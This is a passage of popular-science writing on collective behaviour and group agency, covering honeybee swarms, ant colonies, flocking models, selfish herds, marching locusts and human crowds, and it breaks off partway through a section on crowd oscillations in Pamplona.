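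In late spring, a honeybee queen and about half of her workers leave the hive and gather on a nearby branch. In a swarm of 10,000, several hundred scouts look for a new home while the others keep still and save energy. A scout that finds a suitable cavity does a waggle dance on the surface of the swarm. It runs forward while shaking its abdomen, circles back and repeats the circuit many times. The angle of the run gives the direction of the site, and the duration of the run gives the distance. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may then dance for it too.

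Rock ants either recruit to a nest or don't, but bees also adjust how strongly they recruit. Seeley, Visscher and Passino (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, found that scouts often danced 100 circuits or more after their first trip to an excellent site, and fewer for poorer sites. A scout dances fewer circuits after each later trip and eventually stops, even if the site is excellent.

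This decay widens the gap between sites. Suppose a scout dances 100 circuits for a good site or 40 for a mediocre one after its first trip, and 20 fewer after each later trip. It will dance 100 + 80 + 60 + 40 + 20 = 300 circuits for the good site, but only 40 + 20 = 60 for the mediocre one. The good site's advantage is 2.5 to 1 in the first dance and 5 to 1 overall. Support for a site also fades unless new recruits replace the scouts that stop dancing, so the swarm can agree without any bee being persuaded that its own site was worse.

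Seeley, Visscher and Passino tested the result on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine. The island has almost no trees, so there were few natural cavities to distract the bees. They offered swarms four 15-litre nest boxes and one 40-litre box, which is large enough for a colony's brood and honey. The scouts never found the large box first, but nearly all the swarms chose it.

As in ant colonies, a quorum at the new site triggers a honeybee swarm's preparations to leave, even if the swarm's dancers still disagree. Seeley and Visscher (2003) showed this in *Choosing a home* by counting bees at two nest boxes and listening for piping. Scouts produce this high-pitched vibration against the bodies of other bees, prompting them to warm up their flight muscles. Piping consistently began once 10 to 15 or more bees were at one of the boxes. In one swarm it began twice while the dancing was almost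 evenly divided.

If a quorum of scouts at one site triggers a swarm's departure, spreading the scouts over several good sites should delay it. Seeley, Visscher and Passino tested this by putting five desirable nest boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out among them. The four swarms they tested took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 minutes when there was a single box. A quorum normally indicates that enough scouts have approved of a site, but here the scouts were divided among five boxes, so the swarms kept waiting even though they had several good homes to choose from.

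Swarms coped better with other disturbances. Seeley and Visscher saw piping stop twice when storm clouds gathered, although plenty of scouts were still at the chosen box. After the first storm threat, it resumed when the sky brightened. They also kept most of the queens caged, and those swarms took off for their new home, then turned back and clustered around the queen again. A swarm can therefore reverse its preparations to leave after reaching a quorum. Individual bees responding to the light or noticing the queen's absence could produce each of these corrections, so the corrections alone do not establish that the swarm as a whole keeps track of its situation.

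### Stop signals and the likeness to brains

Two equally good sites are a problem for any procedure that relies on one site gaining more support than the other. Honeybees deal with this using a stop signal, in which a scout butts its head against a dancer and emits a short vibration. After several of these signals, the dancer usually stops dancing.

Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, gave two swarms a choice between identical boxes and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour. While the swarms were choosing, marked scouts delivered 237 stop signals to the dancers under observation, and 213 of these came from scouts that had visited the box the dancer was not advertising. Once piping had begun, scouts stopped dancers for both boxes at about the rates expected from their numbers, which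 probably helps gather all the scouts for the flight. In two further swarms offered only one box, 26% of dancers received stop signals during the choice, compared with 66% in the swarms offered two.

A short model shows how the signals break a tie. Let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to each of two equal sites, and U the share committed to neither. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* describes four processes: uncommitted scouts discover a site (at rate γ), committed scouts abandon it (α), they recruit uncommitted ones (ρ), and they stop supporters of the other site (σ), who then become uncommitted. For site A this gives

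dA/dt = γU − αA + ρAU − σAB

and for site B the same equation with A and B exchanged. Subtracting one from the other gives the change in A's lead:

d(A − B)/dt = (ρU − α)(A − B)

A small lead grows only if ρU is greater than α, that is, if each supporter recruits faster than supporters drop out. Without stop signals, this is never true at an even split, because so many scouts have committed that too few are left to recruit, and any lead shrinks to nothing. Stop signals remove equal numbers of supporters from both sides, since each side's losses depend on the product of A and B. The lead stays the same, but the stopped scouts return to the uncommitted pool, where the larger side recruits more of them. Above a critical rate of stop signals, the tie becomes unstable and chance decides which site wins. Seeley and colleagues found that the deadlock would remain if scouts stopped dancers regardless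 of site, because the larger group would then lose more supporters.

In 2001, the psychologists Marius Usher and James McClelland proposed a model of choice in brains that has almost the same structure as a swarm's choice of nest. In their model, each group of neurons accumulates noisy evidence for one option. The evidence leaks away over time, the groups inhibit one another, and the first group to reach a threshold determines the choice. In the swarm, scouts correspond to active neurons, abandonment to the leak, stop signals to the inhibition, and the quorum to the threshold.

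Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, argued that units that give only all-or-nothing responses, as single neurons have been thought to do, can together rank options as long as their response thresholds differ. They offered workers of the ant *Myrmica kotokui* sugar solutions of 3.5% and 4.0%. Of the 307 workers that responded consistently, 104 drank both, 119 drank only the stronger one and 84 drank neither. In all six whole colonies given access to both solutions, more workers drank the stronger one, and the difference came from the ants with intermediate thresholds. Choosing by a simple count can fail when few ants take part. If seven of eight visitors accept the better option and eight of ten accept the worse one, the count favours the worse one.

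The likeness to brains makes it easier to call a swarm's choice a decision, even though no single bee makes it, but it gives us little reason to think that swarms share other features of brains. The equations require only groups that gain and lose members and inhibit each other, and engineers can build a system that satisfies them but has nothing else in common with a brain.

### Colonies compared with single ants

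A lone *Temnothorax rugatulus* worker can also choose a nest and carry brood into it, so biologists can give an ant and a colony the same task. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt used this to compare how rational the two are, in the economist's sense of having consistent preferences.

*Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (2011) reports experiments with decoys. Suppose one nest is darker and another has a narrower entrance. Both features attract these ants, so neither nest is better in every respect. A decoy is a third nest that is clearly worse than one of the two, for example as dark as the dark one but with an even wider entrance. It should attract no ants, and adding it should not change the preference between the original nests. Adding a decoy did change the preferences of single ants, as it often does for human shoppers, but colonies' preferences stayed the same.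 A scout in a colony typically assesses only one or a few of the nests, so a decoy can distort fewer comparisons.

*Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which lone ants usually picked the better of two nests, but chose almost at random among eight, four of them good and four poor. Colonies did equally well with two nests and with eight. A lone ant had to visit many nests itself, whereas a colony divided the visits among its scouts.

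In 2013, Sasaki, Pratt and colleagues found that colonies chose between two nests better than single ants did when the nests differed little in quality, but worse when they differed a lot. Recruitment can turn a small early lead for one nest into a clear majority, which helps when the nests are hard to tell apart. But it can also amplify a few early mistakes, even when a single ant that had visited both nests would have seen the difference at once.

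The same species provides the best evidence that single ants do compare nests. An ant that judged each nest separately and then forgot it would usually settle sooner with two nests available than with one, and certainly sooner than with only a poor nest. Sasaki and colleagues found that lone ants took longer with two, as expected if they compare the nests. Colonies took less time with two, as expected if they choose whichever nest first gains enough support. These findings are compatible with those from rock ants, which are a different species and were studied working within their colonies. The safest conclusion is that ants can compare nests, but colonies can choose well even if their ants don't.

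In these experiments, the "better" nest is the one with features that ants preferred in earlier studies, but other colonies may not share those preferences. Chan and colleagues expected acorn ants to prefer tall cavities to short ones, but when only the height differed, the colonies favoured the short one. Tests of accuracy depend on such expectations, whereas decoy tests only check whether preferences stay the same when a decoy is added.

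Groups, too, can choose inconsistently. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) modelled groups in which supporters of an option attract more supporters. Depending on the model's settings, 96% of a group could commit to the best option, or only 36%, with 32% at each of two slightly poorer ones. If doubling the supporters more than doubles the attraction, the best strength of feedback depends on the number of options, so a group tuned to choose well among four may choose badly between two. Adding an irrelevant option can then change the group's preference, even though no member has compared the options.

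Nicolis and colleagues suggested that *Temnothorax* colonies mostly escape this because tandem running is a weak form of feedback, roughly proportional to the number of ants already recruiting. The slime mould *Physarum*, which builds up strong tubes to its food, is far more sensitive to added options. But the ants' quorum response rises steeply with the number of ants at a nest, so the model does not guarantee that colonies will be consistent. Their resistance to decoys depends on the strength of the feedback at each stage, and experimenters have tested that resistance with only a few sets of nests.

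### When natural selection gives a colony a purpose

The entomologist William Morton Wheeler applied the word "superorganism" to insect colonies in 1911, comparing queens to an animal's reproductive cells and workers to the rest of its body. Later writers used the word for any group in which competition between groups outweighs competition within them. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) argued that this definition is much too broad, because selection between groups can favour a trait even when the group's features did not evolve for the good of the group.

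Their argument starts from an equation by the geneticist George Price, which divides the effect of selection in two:

expected change in p = cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + average of cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

Here p is a score for the genes behind some trait, w is expected reproductive success, i stands for a group and j for a member of it. The first covariance measures whether groups with more of these genes leave more offspring. The second measures whether members that carry them reproduce more than others in the same group. A gene that makes workers lay their own eggs instead of tending the brood may reduce the colony's output, making the first term negative, and still spread because the second term is large enough. In that case, assuming that the colony maximises its reproduction would lead to the wrong prediction.

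Gardner and Grafen asked when it is legitimate to treat a group as an agent that maximises its reproduction. They set out six links between that description and the genetics. One is that if all groups do as well as possible, no rare new gene can spread. Another is that if no gene can change in frequency and no new one can spread, every group must be doing as well as possible. All six links hold when the members of a group are genetically identical. Four hold when members differ but all have the same expected reproductive success. The other two fail in that case because the genes for a better arrangement may never come together in one group, so the population stays stuck with a worse one. None of the links holds if members differ genetically and can also compete.

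*A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the theory to colonies with one queen and sterile workers. All six links hold in these colonies, even if the workers' genes shape what the colony does. Selection can act on those genes, though, only if the queen is related to the workers. Such colonies are rare, and biologists have described them only in some stingless bees and some ants. In many other species, workers can lay eggs that develop into males, or several queens share a nest. Either condition allows competition within the colony, and all six links then fail.

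Honeybees fall in between. Their workers can lay eggs, but other workers police them by eating most of these eggs. Gardner and Grafen accept that policing suppresses competition so thoroughly that most features of a honeybee colony make sense as serving the colony. They deny that policing evolved to serve the colony, because the colony counts as a unit only once policing is in place. Policing must have spread because it benefited the workers' own genes.

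Sterile workers' interests can also conflict with the queen's. In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs. If the queen has mated once, a worker therefore shares on average three quarters of its genes with a sister and one quarter with a brother, while the queen is equally related to sons and daughters. As a result, selection on workers favours a higher ratio of new queens to males than selection on the queen does. The actual ratio may fall between the two or match one of them, and in either case it need not be the best for the colony.

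Perhaps no real group is entirely free of internal competition, but Gardner and Grafen argue that no animal's body is either, since some genes spread at the expense of the rest, and that biologists still treat animals as units because such cases are exceptions. This makes it reasonable to judge a colony one trait at a time. The queen and workers may be in conflict over the sex ratio, but they all need a sound nest, and a worker gains little from settling in one that the queen never reaches. A colony-level purpose is therefore easiest to defend for activities such as choosing a nest.

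This kind of purpose is still different from agency. Gardner and Grafen borrowed the term "maximising agent" from economics to state what selection favours, and it implies nothing about how a group gathers information or acts on it. A cluster of genetically identical aphids could satisfy all six links without ever making a collective choice, and a committee of unrelated people can make collective choices while satisfying none of the links.

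## Flocks, herds and locust swarms

A honeybee swarm takes hours to choose a nest, and an observer can watch its scouts come and go, but a flock of starlings turns in an instant with no visible signal between the birds. The English naturalist Edmund Selous watched flocks for about 30 years and called the idea that they follow a leader "well-nigh unthinkable", as Hayes recounts in *Flights of Fancy* (2011). In his 1931 book *Thought-Transference (or What?) in Birds*, he concluded that the birds think together by telepathy.

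Selous's evidence was that birds took off or turned at the same moment without any signal he could see. *Thought-Transference (or What?) in Birds* (2010), a short review that shares the book's title, suggests that the birds may have noticed something Selous missed, and that they may have moved one after another, but too fast for the human eye. Hayes added that collective thinking would be slow. If every bird had to tell every other bird which way it wanted to go, a flock of 1,000 would need almost a million messages for each turn, and larger flocks would take longer to react.

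### Three rules and one equation

Craig Reynolds, a computer animator, wanted to show flocks on screen without plotting a path for each bird. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave every simulated bird, or "boid", three rules in order of priority:

1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Match their speed and direction.
3. Stay close to them.

Boids that start out flying at random gather into a flock, and if an obstacle splits the flock, the parts join up again. Each boid responds to its neighbours, not to the flock as a whole. When one turns, its neighbours turn to match it, and the turn spreads as their neighbours do the same. Reynolds suspected that real animals also attend to only a few others, because flocks and schools never seem to become too big to hold together. Herring migrate in schools up to 17 miles long, and no herring could keep track of millions of others.

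Reynolds found the "strong impression of intentional, centralized control" perhaps the most puzzling thing about a flock. He admitted that the validity of his simulations was hard to measure objectively. The simulations agreed with some statistics from real flocks and schools, and many viewers recognized them as flocks at once. The viewers' reaction is weak evidence about birds, since Heider and Simmel's viewers recognized a fight between cardboard triangles just as readily.

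In 1995, the physicist Tamás Vicsek and his co-authors reduced the problem further. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, kept only the matching of directions and added random errors. Their particles move across a flat surface at constant speed. At each time step, every particle takes the average direction of all particles within a distance r, including itself, and then makes a random error:

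θ(t + 1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

Here θ is the particle's direction, the angle brackets stand for the average over its neighbourhood, and Δθ is a random angle between −η/2 and η/2. A larger η means more noise. The average treats directions as arrows, so headings of 350° and 10° average to 0°, not 180°.

To measure order, the physicists added up the velocities of all N particles and divided the length of the result by the length it would have if all of them moved the same way:

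vₐ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (Nv)

The result is 1 when all particles move in the same direction and close to 0 when many particles move in random directions. If three particles head north and a fourth heads east, the result is √10/4, or about 0.79.

Two runs used 300 particles and the same low noise but different densities. In a square 25r wide, each particle had on average about one and a half others within reach, and the particles formed small groups that travelled in different directions. In a square 5r wide, each had about 38 others within reach, and all the particles ended up moving in the same direction, although the rule does not favour any direction.

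Density matters partly because errors cancel out. With η = 2 radians, a particle's random turn is typically about 33° to one side or the other. The average of four such turns is typically off by about 17°, and the average of 36 by only 5.5°. So the more neighbours a particle has, the less noise there is in the direction it copies.

Averaging among neighbours does not fully explain why distant particles agree. A theorem in physics rules out such long-range order at equilibrium in a flat system where particles interact only locally and no direction is special. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) attributes the order in Vicsek's model to movement. The particles meet new neighbours as they travel, so they can influence one another across distances much greater than r.

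Researchers could not check these models against large flocks until they could track individual birds. A team at the University of Rome put cameras on a roof near the city's main railway station and reconstructed the positions of starlings in flocks of up to 4,000. According to Hayes, the results supported local interactions but not the fixed radius. Some flocks were at least twice as dense as others, yet they behaved the same way. The team proposed that a starling responds to its nearest six or seven neighbours, however far away they are. If so, birds in a denser flock have no more neighbours to average over, and the effect of density in Vicsek's model largely disappears.

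The Rome team also subtracted the flock's average velocity from each bird's and found that the small deviations were correlated across the whole flock, however large it was. They wrote that this lets the group "respond as one". The correlation shows that a disturbance on one side of the flock can affect birds on the other. An agent would need its parts to influence each other in this way, but the same thing happens in a traffic jam.

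Birds in a flock do not all follow the same rule. Jackdaws mate for life, and University of Exeter's *Study reveals how social relationships transform bird flocks* (2019) reports that mates fly close together inside large flocks. Paired birds use less energy than unpaired ones, but a flock with many pairs does worse as a whole, because information spreads less easily through it and it responds less well to predators.

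### The selfish herd

Reynolds programmed his boids to stay together. In "Geometry for the Selfish Herd" (1971), the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained why real animals might do so even if it does the group no good. *This Week's Citation Classic* (2007) quotes his example of a circular lily pond where a water snake hunts a colony of frogs. The frogs climb out onto the rim shortly before the snake wakes. The snake then surfaces, looks around and takes the nearest frog.

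Suppose that the snake is equally likely to strike at any point on the rim. A frog's danger then depends on how much of the rim is closer to it than to any other frog, which is half the gap on its left plus half the gap on its right. Take a rim 12 metres around, with frogs at 0, 2, 3 and 7 metres. The frog at 7 metres, D, has the most to fear, so it jumps into the narrow gap between B and C:

| Frog | Position | Its stretch of rim before the jump | Its stretch after D jumps to 2.5 m |
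|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m | 3.5 m | 5.5 m |
| B | 2 m | 1.5 m | 1.25 m |
| C | 3 m | 2.5 m | 4.75 m |
| D | 7 m | 4.5 m | 0.5 m |

D has cut its risk of being the victim from 37.5% to about 4%. A's risk has risen from 29% to 46%, so A now has the best reason to jump. Hamilton wrote that if the frogs keep moving like this, they will "quickly collect in heaps". No frog is trying to form a heap, and the heap doesn't protect the frogs as a group, because the snake still eats one of them.

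In simulations described in the University of Konstanz's *Why selfishness can lead to fairness*, individuals that learned to reduce only their own risk also formed a dense herd. But they kept changing places, so each faced the same average risk over time.

Field studies support the assumption that an animal's position affects its risk. In *Safety in numbers*, Foster describes watching small sardines attack sea skaters, insects that live on the sea's surface, in the Galápagos Islands. The sardines attacked from below, where the insects could not see them coming. Groups of different sizes suffered about the same number of attacks, so an insect in a group of 100 was about 100 times less likely to be attacked than one on its own. Unlike Hamilton's frogs, these insects can all gain from gathering, since one large group attracts fewer attacks than many small ones. For Foster, the most compelling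 evidence is an experiment with decoy seals. Alta De Vos and Justin O'Riain towed groups of four or five decoys behind a boat and varied the distances between them. Great white sharks attacked a decoy more often the larger the decoy-free area around it.

Neither study shows that animals move in the way Hamilton proposed. For *Selfish-herd behaviour of sheep under threat*, King, Wilson and colleagues (2012) fitted 46 sheep and an Australian kelpie, a working dog, with GPS receivers in small backpacks. The dog herded the flock towards an open gate three times on a farm near Adelaide, while the receivers recorded every animal's position each second. According to the University of Cambridge, the sheep headed for the centre of the flock once the dog came within 70 metres, and formed a tight cluster. Scientific American's *Lambs on the Lam Suggest Selfishness Motivates Herd Behavior* describes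 a subtler trigger, in which each sheep responded to the dog's distance from the midpoint of that sheep's neighbours, not to a fixed distance from itself.

The sheep moved as Hamilton's theory predicts, but three trials with one flock and one dog are a small sample. The dog was not trying to eat them, and the sheep may have been used to it. The trials also did not show whether each sheep was trying to put others between itself and the dog or only trying not to be left behind, because either would draw it towards the centre.

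Homing pigeons did not show a similar pattern, although one of the researchers, Alan Wilson, was confident that insects, fish and other animals that swarm, shoal or herd would. In *Absence of "selfish herd" dynamics in bird flocks under threat*, Sankey, Storms and colleagues (2021) chased flocks of 8 to 34 pigeons with a remote-controlled model of a peregrine falcon on 27 flights and left them alone on another 16. The pigeons turned away from the falcon's direction of flight. They also tended to turn towards the centre of their flock, but no more strongly when chased than when left alone. Birds that the falcon approached very closely often left the flock.

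Sankey and colleagues suggested that flying in the same direction protects pigeons better than crowding does. Aligned flocks are faster, and a bird that copies its neighbours' turns can dodge a falcon it has not seen. Pigeons might also collide if they all headed for the middle, although the result was the same without the moments when birds were already very close together. Fish can slow down and form a dense ball, but most birds would stall. Heading for the middle, which suits sheep, may therefore be dangerous or useless for pigeons.

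### How one dog moves a flock

A sheep that runs to the middle of the flock is harder for a predator to single out. But when all the sheep do this, they bunch together, and a single dog can move the whole flock. In *Solving the shepherding problem*, Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014) worked out a rule a dog could follow to do this.

The simulated sheep mostly stand still until the dog comes within a certain distance. Each sheep then moves in a direction that combines heading towards the centre of its nearest neighbours, away from the dog, and away from any sheep that is almost touching it. A little inertia and some random error also affect its direction. If all the sheep are within a set distance of the flock's centre, the dog heads for a point directly behind the flock, on the side away from the target, and drives the flock forward. If any sheep has strayed further, the dog heads for a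 point behind the furthest one and pushes it back towards the others. The dog stops when it gets too close to any sheep.

As the simulated dog drives the flock forward, sheep at the edges drift away, and the dog collects them first on one side and then on the other. It therefore weaves from side to side, a movement that earlier modellers had written into their shepherds' rules. Strömbom and colleagues compared the simulation with GPS data from the 46 sheep. The real and simulated dogs were both most often about 10 metres from the centre of the flock, and they divided their time similarly between collecting and driving. The researchers had set the simulation's parameters to mimic real animals, so some agreement was to be expected.

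The method depends on the sheep's tendency to bunch together. In simulations, it always worked when each sheep responded to at least 53% of the flock. In large flocks, it rarely worked when the sheep responded to only a few neighbours, because the flock tended to break up. So the habit real sheep have of moving toward the centre may protect them from a predator that takes one animal, but it also lets a dog control the whole flock.

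Only the dog and its handler are aiming for the gate, although a distant observer could predict the flock's path quite well by supposing that the flock wanted to reach it. The simulated dog resembles List and Pettit's robot, since it registers that a sheep has strayed and acts to bring it back. The sheep only avoid the dog and stay close to one another, and would do the same if the dog were driving them away from the gate.

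### What marching locusts respond to

Young desert locusts cannot fly, but when they gather in large numbers, they march across the ground in bands, the first stage of a swarm. Earlier laboratory work had made them a model case for Vicsek's theory. *Heart of the Swarm* (Yong, 2013) describes how the biologist Iain Couzin put up to 120 of them in a ring-shaped arena and filmed them for eight hours a day. At a certain density, the milling insects formed clusters that moved together, and at a higher density the clusters merged into a single marching group.

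This looked like the change in Vicsek's simulation, but crowded locusts also tend to be more aligned, so a locust in a dense group sees more neighbours and they move in more similar directions. Couzin later helped to separate the effects of density and alignment. *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* (2025), by Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues, combined field experiments with virtual reality.

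In February 2020, during East Africa's largest locust outbreak in recent years, researchers caught locusts from marching bands in northern Kenya. They clipped the antennae of 89 to remove their sense of smell, painted over the parts of the eyes that detect polarized light in 54, and painted over the eyes completely in 114. They handled another 110 in the same way but left their senses intact. They returned the locusts to an undisturbed part of the band. Those that could still see their neighbours soon marched with them, even without smell or polarized vision. The blinded locusts kept moving but went in random directions, although other locusts were jostling them on all sides.

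So a locust has to see to march with the others, and touch alone does not tell it which way to go. Sayin and colleagues concluded that vision is also enough on its own. The virtual reality experiments support this better than the field tests because virtual locusts cannot be smelled or touched, while the locusts with clipped antennae could still feel their neighbours.

In the laboratory, each locust walked freely on a device that cancelled out its movement and kept it in the middle of a panoramic display showing a band of 64 virtual locusts. The researchers independently varied the band's density, from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre, and its order, from 0 (all moving at random) to 1 (all moving the same way). Each locust experienced one combination for 20 minutes, and the analysis covered 421 trials.

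A real locust's alignment with the band depended strongly on how ordered the band was, and not significantly on its density. The locust followed even a sparse band if its members headed the same way, but did not follow a dense, disorderly one. The locusts covered similar total distances in all conditions, so disorder changed where they went more than how much they walked.

These trials measured how one locust responds to a computer-controlled band, so they could not show whether a group of real locusts would become more orderly as it got denser. To test that, the researchers went back to the earlier data from the ring-shaped arena. After allowing for the statistical effects of comparing groups of different sizes, they found no dependence on density there either.

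Many animals turn by reflex to follow a moving background, but this reflex cannot be what makes a locust join a march. It was a possible explanation because a marching band fills much of a locust's view with movement in one direction. Researchers tested locusts that had grown up alone, which avoid other locusts, and locusts that had grown up in company, which seek them out. Both kinds turned to follow a pattern of moving dots, the solitary ones slightly more. But only the sociable ones marched along with an orderly virtual band.

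The most telling experiment placed each of 50 locusts midway between two virtual bands marching in the same direction. The bands were 8 cm away in some trials and 50 cm in others. Each virtual locust vanished after a tenth of a second, so the real one could not follow any individual. In older models that combine attraction and alignment, the pulls to the left and right cancel out, and the locust should march forward between the bands. A reflex to follow moving scenery would have the same result. Most of the locusts headed straight for one band or the other, roughly at right angles to the march.

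### Bearings in place of alignment

Sayin and colleagues proposed that a locust tracks where its neighbours are but not which way they are facing. In their model, the locust's brain contains a ring of nerve cells, each representing a direction. Seeing a neighbour excites the cells for that neighbour's direction, which creates a bump of activity on the ring. Cells excite others close to them on the ring and inhibit those further away, so the bumps merge or compete until one remains. The locust then heads in the direction that bump represents.

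If two neighbours are ahead, one 10° to the left and one 10° to the right, their bumps overlap and merge, and the locust walks between them. If one neighbour is directly to the left and the other directly to the right, the bumps are too far apart to merge. They inhibit each other until a small random advantage for one of them grows, and the locust goes to that side. Stop signals break ties between nest sites in much the same way, except that the competition is between bees rather than inside one insect.

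The model also predicted that a locust following two others marching side by side would stay between them while they were close together, and choose one once the gap exceeded a critical width. Eleven locusts in virtual reality did this. Switching to one target has an advantage over averaging alone. When Strömbom and colleagues made their simulated dog respond only to the 20 sheep nearest to it, it failed to bring in a flock of 201 in 44 of 100 runs, typically because it got trapped between two or more clusters.

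Pursuing neighbours can produce a march without any rule of alignment, because a locust that follows another walking away will soon be walking in the same direction. Locusts placed just behind a receding virtual band marched about as far as those in the middle of one, and recordings of 2,000 real locusts in an arena also showed them following those close in front. Order may matter so much because a locust in an orderly band will travel the same way whichever neighbour it follows, while in a disorderly band each new neighbour leads it in a different direction. Simulated groups that used the ring model did become highly ordered.

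### Rules that suffice and rules that animals use

A simulation that reproduces a pattern shows that its rules are sufficient to produce it. This made Selous's telepathy unnecessary as an explanation, but it does not show whether the animals use those rules, since quite different rules may produce the same pattern. Vicsek's particles, for example, form an orderly march by copying directions, while the simulated locusts form one by pursuing their neighbours.

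A third set of rules also produces moving herds. Yang and Schmickl (2019), in *Collective Motion as an Ultimate Effect in Crowded Selfish Herds*, simulated prey on a grid that could move only into empty squares. In each generation, offspring of better-protected animals replaced those with the fewest neighbours. The prey could sense how crowded nearby squares were, but not which way their neighbours were heading. They first evolved to form small groups, then large, stationary herds. Finally, animals at the edge, unable to push into the crowded middle, evolved to keep moving along the outside until others were more exposed, which made the whole herd drift in one direction. In the version where animals could easily squeeze past their neighbours, the herds stayed put.

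To decide between such explanations, researchers need a situation in which the explanations predict different behaviour. Alignment and pursuit both produce a march, so researchers have to watch a locust between two bands rather than one in an orderly band. The ring model has passed that test, which is better evidence for it than its ability to simulate a swarm. But this evidence is behavioural, and biologists have not yet identified the circuits that locusts use to pursue their neighbours.

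The locust results do not rule out alignment in other species. Sankey and colleagues found that pigeons turned towards their neighbours' average direction, and that this tendency was stronger than their attraction to the flock's centre. But the analysis relied on statistical associations in free flight, and older locust data had also seemed to support alignment until an experiment separated the possible causes. None of the studies described here tested a pigeon between two virtual flocks, so the pigeon's rule is less certain than the locust's.

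In the Max Planck Society's *Rewriting the rules of locust swarms* (2025), Couzin said that locusts should be modelled as "cognitive agents" that process their surroundings and decide where to go next. Such a locust does more than one of Vicsek's particles, but the swarm still makes no decision of its own, because in the model directions compete only within each insect's brain.

In Kenya, many of the 56 locust bands whose direction researchers recorded were marching along a north to north-east axis, with no clear relation to the weather, slope or sun. This might suggest a common destination, or the bands could share a direction because their members respond to the same unknown cue. To support the idea that a band has a goal, researchers would have to turn one off its course and see whether it found its way back.

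## Human crowds and copied choices

People in a crowd, unlike locusts in a band, can say afterwards what they were trying to do, but their accounts have not settled whether a crowd has a mind of its own. Psychologists were arguing about this more than a century ago, long before anyone could measure how crowds move.

### The crowd mind and its critic

In *The Crowd* (1895), the French writer Gustave Le Bon argued that a gathering can acquire a "collective mind" and become "a single being". He compared it to a living body, which has properties that none of its cells has. He thought a great national event could turn thousands of scattered people into a crowd, but that a thousand people who merely happened to be in the same square were not one.

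Le Bon thought that large numbers make people feel invincible and that anonymity removes their sense of responsibility. In his account, feelings and acts then spread by contagion and, above all, members become as open to suggestion as someone under hypnosis. He concluded that a crowd is always less intelligent than its members are alone, though it may behave better or worse than they would. One of his examples was the night of 4 August 1789, when French nobles voted to give up their privileges. He was sure that none of them would have done so alone. But peasants were attacking manor houses that summer, so each noble had a reason to make concessions even without the influence of the others.

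The American psychologist Floyd Allport, in *Social Psychology* (1924), called the crowd mind a fallacy because consciousness depends on a nervous system and a crowd doesn't have one. People get more excited in a mob than they would at home because each responds to excited neighbours. Allport also thought the idea of a crowd mind was circular, since it explains why a crowd is irrational by saying that crowds have irrational minds, and that it gives no reason why one crowd should differ from another. Even when an army obeys "as one man", each soldier is obeying individually, and the army's supposed personality is a set of habits that a soldier still has when he goes home on leave.

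The point about nervous systems counts against crowds being conscious, but List and Pettit's conditions for agency don't require consciousness. Allport's other claim, that what a crowd does is just the sum of what its members do, is true only if that sum includes how they respond to one another. Those responses may explain most of the crowd's behaviour, as they do in a traffic jam, which nobody could predict by watching one driver on an empty road. In 1962, Allport accepted that rejecting the idea of a crowd mind would still leave the problem of describing what is different about behaviour in crowds.

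### How walkers form lanes

People walking in opposite directions along a busy corridor usually sort themselves into lanes. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (1995), reproduced this with simulated walkers who all follow one rule:

acceleration = (v₀e − v)/τ + repulsion from other people + repulsion from walls

Here v is the walker's velocity, v₀ the preferred speed, e the direction of the destination and τ the time the walker takes to correct a deviation. The average preferred speed was 1.34 metres per second, and τ was half a second. If someone slows a typical walker to 0.84 metres per second, the first term makes the walker speed up again at (1.34 − 0.84)/0.5 = 1 metre per second squared. Repulsion falls off quickly with distance, and people outside the walker's field of view count half as much. These "social forces" represent a walker's motivation to speed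 up, slow down or step aside, rather than physical pushes.

Lanes form even though the rule doesn't include them. A walker who keeps meeting people head-on has to keep stepping aside, but one who ends up behind somebody going the same way has fewer people to dodge and tends to stay there. Everybody gains, because dodging takes time. Four lanes formed on a simulated walkway 10 metres wide, and each further 2.8 metres of width added about one more. When two simulated groups met at a narrow door, they took turns as if they were being polite, although the rule contains nothing about taking turns. Once one person had got through, others heading the same way could follow easily, until pressure from the group on the far side stopped them and the flow reversed.

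Lanes form only if most people are heading in one of two main directions, which need not be opposite. Bacik, Sobota and colleagues (2025), in *Order–disorder transition in multidirectional crowds*, calculated that lanes should disappear once the directions within each of two opposing streams have a standard deviation above about 13°. To test this, they ran 45 trials with volunteers in a gymnasium, in sessions of 83 and 70 people. Each volunteer had a card showing where to enter and leave a marked area 8 metres long, and the only other instruction was not to bump into anyone. Lanes disappeared at about 16°, close to the prediction, and people in the disordered crowds walked about 30% more slowly than people in lanes.

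The volunteers had the same instructions in every trial, and nothing in the crowd restored the lanes when the directions became too varied. So the lanes were a by-product of avoiding collisions, not a goal of the crowd. In practice, a wider pedestrian crossing may add less capacity than planners expect, because it lets people cross at an angle.

Science News reports that telling everyone to pass on the right slows them all down, because the lanes tilt away from the direction people want to go. Tim Rogers, one of Bacik's co-authors, told the magazine that "anarchy is enough". That may be good advice for a crowd with room to walk, as in the gymnasium, which rarely held more than 0.4 people per square metre. Crowds become dangerous at more than ten times that density.

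### Oscillations in a packed square

Every year on 6 July, more than 5,000 people fill a square in Pamplona, Spain, for the opening of the San Fermín festival. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed four of these gatherings from the surrounding buildings for *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025). During the last hour before the opening, the average density rose steadily to nearly six people per square metre, with up to nine in some spots. The crowd's movement changed abruptly roughly half an hour before the opening, when the average density passed about four people per square metre.

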